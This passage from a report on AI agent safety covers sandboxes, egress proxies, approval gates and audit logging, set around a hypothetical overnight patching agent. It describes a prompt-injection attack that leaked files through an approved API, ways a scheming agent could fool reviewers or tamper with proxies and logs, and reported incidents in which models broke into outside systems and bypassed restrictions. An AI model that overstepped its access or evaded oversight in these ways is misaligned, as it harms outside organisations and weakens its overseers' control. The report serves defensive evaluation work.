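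By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site that a program asks for but does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox might use this to reach sites that are not on the allowed list. Operators who need a stronger guarantee have to run a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, which takes more work to set up.

Shared services are programs outside the sandbox that do things for the code inside. Anthropic cautions against letting a sandbox contact Docker's control service, for example, because that access amounts to control of the host. More generally, gVisor's developers say a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture", because an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service on the host doesn't need to escape the sandbox.

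Some of the agent's own tools may also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic's comparison of its sandbox options, Claude Code's built-in file tools, connectors to other services and automatic scripts run directly on the host, so they depend on permission rules. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine isolates these tools too.

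### Controls outside the environment

If the patching agent gains full administrator rights inside its sandbox, through a flaw or because somebody granted them for convenience, it can switch off a firewall running there, change the file permissions and stop the logging program. It cannot switch off a firewall on the host unless it also escapes the sandbox.

By Anthropic's count, Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work against an agent with full rights inside the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic kept minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection. An evaluator who assumes a hostile agent should rely little on the four guest mechanisms if the agent has any plausible way to gain full rights.

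*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a working setup for one developer that applies this idea consistently. The firewall inside the virtual machine is off because the host does all the filtering. The agent can copy the project's code from a read-only folder but cannot write anything back to it. At the end of each day, the developer manually fetches the agent's changes into a separate branch.

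AISI's testing software has a similar design. The program that runs the test sits outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day attack that program from inside the sandbox, and is researching defences.

An outside program can also weaken a sandbox if it can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. If a command fails because of them, Claude can ask the user for permission to run it again without the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues without it. Administrators can turn both behaviours off, and should do so for an agent that works at night when nobody is reading warnings.

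*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature and concludes that agents are safer when the system's structure enforces its boundaries than when a prompt only describes them. The paper identifies five boundaries, which separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the wider environment. A sandbox mainly protects the execution boundary. It does not help an agent tell a user's request from an instruction that someone planted in a document.

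### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products. The code Claude writes in claude.ai, the company's chat service, runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container with temporary files. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on a programmer's computer, and Cowork uses a virtual machine on an office worker's computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
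|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers, and any connectors | Most files for reading; the project folder for writing; no network by default | The folder the user selects, approved destinations, and any connectors |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing about the isolation | Shell commands that need an exception | No shell commands, but which folder to share |
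| Remaining blast radius, according to Anthropic | The container on the server | The local project folder | The selected folder |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

The claude.ai design restricts the agent the most. The agent cannot access files on the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly needs to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from one another. This design suits short tasks, such as making a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet, but it gives the agent no lasting workspace for a longer project.

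Claude Code originally asked its user to approve every write, shell command and network request. The sandbox cut these prompts by 84%, because the agent can now act without asking within fixed limits. To judge the remaining prompts, the user must still be able to read shell commands. The blast radius also looks larger than the project folder, the limit Anthropic gives, if the operator allows any network destinations. By default, the agent can read files far outside that folder, and it might send them to those destinations.

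Anthropic judged that office workers could not reasonably evaluate shell commands, so Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine with a fixed boundary instead of relying on them to do so. Users choose which folder the virtual machine can access, and they can make it read-only or allow changes but not deletions. A misbehaving agent could still ruin everything in a folder it has full rights to. The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the employer's security software.

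In Cowork's first version, the program that runs the agent by calling the model and passing on its commands was inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that program to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security. It also moved local connectors to the host, partly because some of them have to work with other programs there. The virtual machine doesn't contain what those connectors do, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

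The temporary container is the closest model for the patching agent's tests, because nobody is awake to judge exceptions and only the finished patch needs to be kept overnight. The company would still have to let the sandbox fetch packages, and that permission deserves more suspicion than it usually gets.

### Files that left through an approved destination

Cowork limits outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains, which includes Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could be sent out through this API. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a document with hidden instructions led the agent to upload a user's confidential property files to somebody else's Anthropic account without needing human approval. Willison (2026) summarised the result on 14 January in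 *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

PromptArmor staged the attack itself, mainly against Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting planted instructions. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

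The files left without any escape from the virtual machine. The egress proxy let them through because their destination, Anthropic's API, was on its approved list. Permission to contact the API included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. Because of this case, Anthropic now treats approving a destination as granting access to every function available there.

Anthropic narrowed that permission with a second proxy, which checks for the session's token and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy had to go inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to the server as any other customer's.

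Because of that position, an agent with full rights inside the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. The repair therefore works well against a planted instruction but less well against a model that is actively trying to send data out.

Anthropic also found that the established tools in its products (gVisor, the hypervisor and the system-call filters) held up, while the proxy its own engineers wrote failed. A company that builds its own egress proxy should expect to find most of its mistakes there.

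The patching company would face the same problem if its sandbox fetched packages from a public code-hosting site. The agent needs to download files, but the site also lets account holders publish them. A proxy that decrypts traffic could allow downloads from particular addresses and refuse uploads, or the company could copy the packages it needs to an internal server that accepts no uploads from the sandbox. Either way, whoever approves a destination has to list what the agent could do there, including with an account the company doesn't own.

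### Scoring a sandbox

The word "sandbox" covers all these designs, so a reader can tell little from it about what an agent can do. A developer writing as georgebuilds proposed a common scale in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that began in March 2026. The full rules, in SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, divide a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and records. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4.

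| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | Cooperative: the code inside can ignore or undo the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A process sandbox with system-call filters |
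| 4 | Structural: the thing at risk is absent, or hardware separates it | No network device; a minimal virtual machine |

gVisor scores 3 for separation from the host. A second score, from 0 to 3, records how fine the control is. A simple on/off switch gets 1, a list of approved addresses gets 2, and rules that depend on the content of each request get 3.

The taxonomy's most useful rule is that an inner layer cannot be stronger than the layer that encloses it. If a container scores 2, a file limit that depends on it cannot score higher. A credential proxy on the host can still score 4, because code that escapes the container doesn't have the credentials. The rules also cap any limit with an escape hatch at 1.

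Scoring each layer separately shows weaknesses that an overall grade would hide. In the announcement, the cloud service E2B scores 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. georgebuilds considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials the most common setup, and says it gives a false sense of security. No product in the first batch covered all seven layers well. The taxonomy suggests combining products and taking the higher score for each layer.

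That method assumes the two products cover the same actions. A strict network filter from one product adds nothing if the agent's connectors belong to the other product and bypass the filter. The score for a combination is a prediction, and somebody has to test it on the actual system.

A more serious flaw is that the threat ratings don't account for how fine-grained the controls are. The taxonomy counts data theft as "addressed" if the file, network and credential controls each have a strength of at least 2. Cowork would probably have passed before its repair, since its virtual machine could access only the selected folder, a proxy enforced the list of domains, and the user's credentials stayed outside. The files still got out because the network control, though strong, was too coarse. Evaluators should use the scores for the separate layers and disregard the threat ratings.

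The scores also rest on little evidence so far. georgebuilds calls the first version "pending community review" and reports scores for 26 products. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* says that almost all of these scores came from documentation instead of hands-on tests. The article is a favourable account by the chief executive of Coder, which sells software in this field, so its criticism is more credible than its praise. The article also notes that no layer covers what happens after containment fails.

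The project supplies a program that tests a sandbox from inside, for example by checking whether code can get around a proxy. The program can't detect logging on the host, and it wrongly reports no isolation inside some virtual machines. It would still give an evaluator better evidence than a product's documentation if someone runs it with the settings used in production.

### Harm through the permitted output

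The patching agent is useful only if some of its work leaves the sandbox. A sandbox can restrict that output to a finished patch, but it cannot determine whether the patch is any good. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes the risk of inaccurate or manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility.

Bad output can also do damage before anyone relies on it, because trusted programs outside the sandbox may act on it automatically. A programmer's tools may run scripts that come with a project, and a build server may follow instructions in the files it compiles. The agent then affects a machine it could not reach directly. Destroying the sandbox afterwards does not help, since the files are already outside. According to the taxonomy, this can happen even with the strongest kind of virtual machine if the agent can write to a shared folder.

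*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes this problem in an attempt to hide part of a research program from a coding agent. The compiler had to read the protected files, and the agent had to see the results of an ordinary build. The paper concludes that the build instructions must also be treated as trusted, because an agent that can edit them can influence what the compiler does with its greater access. None of the mechanisms it considers addresses this risk.

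The company can make this kind of harm less likely by keeping build instructions and automatic scripts read-only, holding the agent's changes in a separate layer until an engineer has inspected them, and compiling the patch in a second sandbox with no credentials. But the production servers eventually have to run the patch with the rights production software needs, including access to the customer database.

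## Which actions should need approval, and does approval work?

Having an engineer approve every step between the sandbox and the production servers would leave little reason to use the agent, so the company has to choose a few actions that need approval. It also has to know how good the approval decisions are.

### Sorting actions by need, reversibility and reach

The company should block any action that no patching task requires, because asking for approval would only give someone the chance to approve it by mistake. The agent's own opinion of what it needs shouldn't count. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read the records and propose corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details should need separate authorisation, even if the agent concludes that the change would resolve a discrepancy.

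For the actions that the task does need, the company can ask how easily it could undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a default for each:

- **No effect:** the agent acts freely.
- **Restorable:** the agent acts, then notifies someone.
- **Compensable at a known cost:** the agent asks, or draws on a budget that someone approved in advance.
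- **Hard to recover:** the agent asks every time.
- **Irreversible:** the agent never acts alone.

An action counts as restorable only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command is not enough, because it can also erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the edits that a colleague had made since. The patching agent could do the same on a larger scale by restoring last night's database, which would erase the morning's orders.

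The company also has to consider an action's reach, meaning how many servers, customers or outsiders it affects, because even a reversible action can do harm before it is reversed. A bad update that is a nuisance on one server could close the business for a night when installed on every server at once, even if the agent can reverse every installation.

The kind of action is too crude a basis for deciding what needs approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action and ranks deployment to production second, just below creating other agents. On that scale, the patching agent's routine deployments are nearly as serious as anything it could do. The company has to look at the details of each call, such as which package is being deployed and to how many servers.

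| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read fault notices; test code in the sandbox | Nothing outside changes | None | Runs freely |
| Install a vendor's update on one listed server | Yes, with yesterday's version saved | One server | Runs, then notifies the engineers |
| Restart a service | Not the short outage | Users of that service | Runs, up to a nightly limit |
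| Release company code that the agent rewrote | The code, but not a data leak it causes | Potentially every customer | One engineer approves |
| Delete a backup more than thirty days old | No | Potentially every customer | One engineer approves |
| Restructure the customer database; update all servers at once | Only with difficulty | Every customer | Two engineers approve |
| Read customer records; delete a newer backup; change the logs or its own policy | Often not | Potentially every customer | Refused outright |

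Some of these are judgement calls, and a bank might want two people to approve every backup deletion. NVIDIA recommends a similar set of tiers, in which users cannot approve actions that their company has prohibited outright. It also advises against letting one approval cover later repetitions of the same action.

### Decisions by rules, people and models

An approval gate is purely preventive only if a fixed rule makes the decision. A person or a model has to recognise the harm and will sometimes miss it. Many systems combine rules, people and models. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the developer labels each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. File uploads always go to a person for approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a model decides whether a person needs to approve it. If the model wrongly decides that a click doesn't need approval,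 the person has no chance to refuse it.

Product terms can obscure the difference between a model's judgement and a technical block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. The automated reviewer is designed never to approve these actions, but it is a model and first has to recognise that a command falls into the category. An egress block stops the same transfer without relying on that recognition.

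An evaluator should therefore treat a model reviewer as part of monitoring when measuring miss rates. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and a separate monitor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 3.4% of harmful actions would get past both, but up to 17% could if the same commands confuse both models. An evaluator who classified the reviewer as access control might never check for that overlap.

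### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Anthropic's usage records show that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and a newer count puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't show how many requests users should have refused. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Prompts fell by 84% after Claude Code introduced its sandbox, but that figure measures interruptions and doesn't directly measure harm.

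Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests, using a research vendor and 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

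The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This is the best available evidence of approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose when to make the swap at random. If not, people who rushed through their prompts may be overrepresented in the later group.

The testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic sells the product that outperformed them. An engineer protecting the company's own servers would probably do better than 13.6%, but the result would have to be far better before an evaluator could treat a tired engineer's approval as a strong safeguard.

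*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people under easier conditions. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions described in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, while people who saw only the requests a model passed on to them blocked 53.9%.

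A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the company's administrators should write the "never" rules in advance.

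Poor approval prompts also make review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

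Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. The patching company could go further and use a program outside the model to state the server, the package and whether a saved version exists, so that engineers don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

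Too many approval prompts can lead people to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### Models that review requests for access

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to leave the sandbox to a second model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. A request goes through these steps:

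1. Codex works inside the sandbox, where routine actions need no review.
2. If it needs something outside, such as a blocked website, it submits a request.
3. The reviewer, a separate Codex agent, reads the request along with the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and results. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses, and gives a reason.
5. After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn.

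Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Users therefore faced three prompts instead of 720.

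The approval rate of about 99% has the same weakness as Anthropic's 93%, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial cases of overeager behaviour, and it refused 90.3% of them. They warn that the reviewer does not protect against a scheming model, which might submit harmless-looking requests or do its damage inside the sandbox. Control evaluations assume the model is scheming, so the 90.3% refusal rate does not necessarily apply there.

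Anthropic's reviewer receives less information than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent can't argue for approval. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

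The 83% catch rate for auto mode comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out anything nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate, 81%, on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear.

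The miss rate also depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Auto mode begins with a quick check, which on its own missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check reconsiders whatever the quick one flags. Adding it reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Programmers may prefer to use both checks, but a company with customer data on its servers might reasonably use only the quick one, because it misses fewer overeager actions.

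Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and much of the patching agent's work involves such changes. Its finding that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands casts some doubt on this advice. The advice could still be sound if an engineer reviews a few important changes carefully, but the experiment did not test that kind of review.

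### Two-person approval

Google employees must give a business justification and get approval from another authorised person before they can access a production service. Google calls this multi-party authorization. Even after approval, the employee works through a "safe proxy" that accepts only a defined set of commands.

Google estimates that its Zero Touch Prod programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The programme requires every production change to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited emergency procedure. This retrospective estimate covers all of these measures together, so it does not show how much a second approver contributes, and controlled evidence on that point is missing.

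Requiring two approvers could still let most dangerous commands through. If each missed them as often as Anthropic's testers did (86.4% of the time), and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 75% of them (0.864 × 0.864). The result could be worse if each assumed the other had checked. Two approvers help most when each reviews carefully and has separate information, for example if one reads the code and the other tests the restored backup.

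The company also has to decide whether the agent counts as one of the two required parties. Google treats code review as a form of multi-party authorization, since a second person checks the first person's code. If the patching agent wrote the code, review by one engineer technically satisfies this rule. But a control evaluation assumes that the agent may be hostile, so the engineer is the only trusted party. For the most serious changes, the company needs two engineers in addition to the agent.

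### How many decisions can a reviewer handle?

Suppose the patching agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the engineers spend two minutes on each approval decision. If 2% of the actions need approval, the engineers make 20 decisions, which take 40 minutes. If 30% do, they make 300, which take ten hours. Three hundred is also far more than the fifty prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

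Sorting actions by reversibility does not necessarily reduce the number of approvals. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to recorded runs of an agent doing harmless tasks, it would have paused 1,904 of 8,761 calls (about 22%), slightly more than a simple rule that mostly paused anything that changed data. A rule that paused only high-severity actions needed 1,087 approvals, but in a separate set of runs it covered only 9 of 29 identifiable attack actions, while their scheme covered all 29. The comparison used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no live users.

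The company can do better by making the actions less risky. If the agent saves the old version before every update and works on one server at a time, many installations no longer need approval. OpenAI similarly advises Codex operators to adjust the sandbox's limits to cover common safe work if too many mundane requests reach the reviewer. Exceptions have to stay narrow, because permission to run any Python command, for example, would remove most of the sandbox's restrictions.

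The company can also have people approve plans in advance, when they have time to review them. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety, but they evidently gave the plans more thought. An engineer could review the patching agent's list of servers and packages in the afternoon, and the policy checker could hold the agent to that list overnight. Any request outside the list would wait until morning or go to the engineer on call, and if nobody answered, the action would not run.

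## What records does incident response need?

Some harmful actions will get past the permissions, the sandbox and the approvals. Engineers then have to find out what the agent did, stop it and repair the damage. Much of what they can learn depends on what the company recorded at the time.

A monitor has to decide quickly whether a command looks harmful. A log can't stop a command, but people can use it later to answer questions that nobody thought to ask while the agent was running. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reread old records of its security tests to find out whether its models had reached the internet, which neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known was possible.

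This kind of search is impossible if the company keeps only the monitor's verdicts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now offers business customers a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but a supplier that keeps no data cannot reread a session in which its monitor flagged nothing. Customers who may need to reread such sessions must keep their own logs.

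### What to record for each action

Suppose the engineers arrive one morning to find a flawed encryption library on web-14. A log entry that reads "patch-agent installed a package" won't help them much. They need these details:

| What to record | Entry for this action | What responders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and model | The run's number and the exact model version | Find other runs that may have the same fault |
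| Authority | Tonight's task, and the engineer who approved the server list | Tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or followed bad ones |
| Credential | The session token's reference number, but not the token | Cancel the right token |
| Arguments | web-14, and the package's name, version and source | Find every other server with that package |
| Result | Installation complete at 02:14; service running | Separate attempts from completed actions |
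| Configuration | The policy, sandbox settings and open network routes | Work out what else the agent could have done |

The configuration entry has to describe the settings actually in force. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. A record copied from the tests' design would have repeated the mistake. A small program that tried to reach an outside address before each run and logged the result could have revealed the open access.

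Investigators need a record of the exact model version because they may need to run the model again. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the old transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence shown to them, to see whether their actions changed. One research model had originally stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic could not have discovered this from a summary of the original run.

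Detailed records create risks because arguments and results can contain passwords, customer data, or instructions that another agent might follow. After the exercise in which Claude sent an employee's credentials away, Anthropic staff shared the harmful prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

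### Shared accounts

If a patching agent, two engineers and a backup script all log in as "admin", a log entry that reads "admin deleted backup" could refer to any of them. Each agent therefore needs its own account, and each run needs its own token because two runs of the same agent may overlap.

Credential isolation can make it hard to tell which run sent a request. The proxy adds the same server password to every request it forwards, so the server's log shows only the proxy's account, and investigators need the proxy's log as well. The proxy should give each request a reference number that appears in both logs. Otherwise investigators will have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several agents are working at once.

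### Protecting the log from the agent

In the company's original setup, the patching agent could alter its own logs. The company can prevent this in five steps:

1. A program outside the agent's environment writes the records. The policy checker can do this, because it handles the tool calls anyway. It records each request before forwarding it and the result afterwards, so a crash leaves a request without a result instead of no trace at all.
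2. The checker sends each record immediately to a log server on another machine, using an account that can add records but cannot change or delete them.
3. The log server saves the records to write-once storage, which refuses changes and deletions until a date the company has set.
4. Different people administer the log server and the production servers. An agent that gains an administrator's rights in production still has none over the log.
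5. Each record includes a number and a fingerprint of the previous record, which is a short code computed from its contents. If someone alters or removes a record, the fingerprints no longer match.

If the log server is unreachable, the checker should stop forwarding a privileged agent's calls. Otherwise, an agent that cut the connection could keep working without a record.

These steps protect records from later changes, but they do not ensure that the records were accurate when written. An agent's description of its own work needs particular caution. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The transcripts were good evidence of which commands Claude ran but much weaker evidence of why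 it ran them.

### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their computers, which monitors running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, customers' security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The isolation that contained the agent also kept the security software out, so the virtual machine looked like a single program.

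Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but concedes that this is "not the same as live monitoring". The logs can help a customer investigate a leak the next day, but they can help stop it only if somebody happens to retrieve them while it is happening.

The patching company would face a similar choice with its test sandbox. A recorder on the host can capture the commands sent into the sandbox and the network requests that leave it, but it may miss what a program does inside, such as which files it opens. A recorder inside the sandbox can capture those details, but the agent can tamper with it more easily. The company should use both and treat any mismatch between their records as an alarm.

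### Tracing an action to its cause

Even a complete list of actions may not explain them. Suppose the agent read a false notice at 01:50 and installed the flawed library at 02:14. Both events are in the log, but nothing in it links them. Anthropic describes the same difficulty when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, because the log shows only a successful, authorised call. That is one reason Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them.

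Researchers call a record that includes these links execution provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the subject and represents a run as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information, such as a document or a tool's output, and steps, such as a search or a tool call. Labelled links record how the nodes relate. In the example, one link would connect the false notice to the version number in the installation request.

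The survey distinguishes information that influences an action from evidence that supports it. The false notice influenced the installation but gave no good reason for it. An investigator needs to know about the influence to see what went wrong, and about the missing support to see what the agent should have checked. When information may have fed into a conclusion but nobody has recorded whether it supports that conclusion, Wang and colleagues add only a "candidate" link.

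Developers can already record instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, changes to an agent's memory and messages between agents, but connecting these records reliably is harder. Wang and colleagues found that few systems record detailed provenance and also support several uses of it, such as auditing and recovery, and that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain. They also found little reporting of traces that show whether they have been tampered with. This is the most serious gap for a control evaluation, because a hostile agent that can edit the records can point investigators to the wrong cause.

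These findings come from a survey of papers found by following citations, so it may have missed relevant systems. Of the 71 works, 17 are preprints without peer review, mostly in the areas closest to incident response, including observing running agents.

### Anthropic's search of its old records

A harmful action can remain in a log for months before anyone finds it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, but the review did not begin until 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

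Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often an agent makes common mistakes, but a poor way to find rare and serious ones. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

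The first search was also incomplete. It relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, about seven months earlier.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

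Finding the four known cases again is some evidence that the method works. But a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models, and a control evaluation cannot assume that the reviewer is independent or honest. Anthropic found that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. A stronger check would compare the transcripts with network records that no model wrote.

*Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes further cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. According to a White House statement, they were discovered in late September. Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local governments. Anthropic considers these cases less severe than the earlier ones and says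 they had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 once sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that a filter or reviewer marked the tip as spam, so it went no further. Little in the form could have helped the police connect the tip to a model, which made Anthropic's own records much more important.

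Investigators may have many more records to work through. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Some cases came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and most are not known to have caused real harm. The total is therefore a poor measure of damage, but it suggests that sorting the cases will take a great deal of work.

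### From the record to a response

In the four incidents that Anthropic studied, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching the logs with authority to stop the runs would have had hours to act. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The package stayed online for about an hour until the public registry's own security system removed it, and Anthropic's log of the run did not lead to its being removed any sooner.

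The same is true of an alarm that reaches someone who cannot stop the agent. If an agent does damage at a steady rate, the total is roughly:

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the patching agent starts copying 500 customer records a minute at one in the morning. If an alarm reaches an engineer at 01:05 and she cancels the agent's token at 01:15, the agent will have copied 7,500 records. If she gets the same alarm but only an administrator who starts work at nine can cancel the token, the agent will have copied 240,000. Better logging would barely change the second figure. The company needs to give the engineer on call the power to stop the agent, and to practise using it.

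She may also have to stop more than one run. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, before it had identified the three incidents. After the later discoveries, it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The patching company could suspend every run that used the same model version, policy or package source if its records include those details.

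Cancelling the agent's token does not disable other credentials the agent has obtained. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude extracted passwords or keys from an outside organisation's systems, and these could still work after the run ended. Responders have to search the recorded results for any credential the agent saw, then ask its owner to replace it.

To repair the servers, the engineers need a backup from before the first harmful action. The log can show when that action happened, but the backup may no longer exist. If the company deletes backups after thirty days and discovers the problem after seven months, as Anthropic did with the January incident, every remaining copy may include the damage. The company should decide how long to keep logs and backups based on how late it might discover a problem. Restoring the servers, even perfectly, does not undo a data leak.

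Other organisations may also have damage to repair. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified those affected on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything, so they depended on Anthropic's records to learn of the problem. US officials said on 9 October that they now require AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary.

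The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that few other developers could afford a search on Anthropic's scale. A company that keeps poor records, or never reads them, will have less to report. A duty to notify therefore needs to come with a duty to keep adequate records and search them.

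## What did the incidents of 2026 show about each safeguard?

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, records when the break-ins, alarms and staff decisions happened, often to the minute, so readers can judge each safeguard separately.

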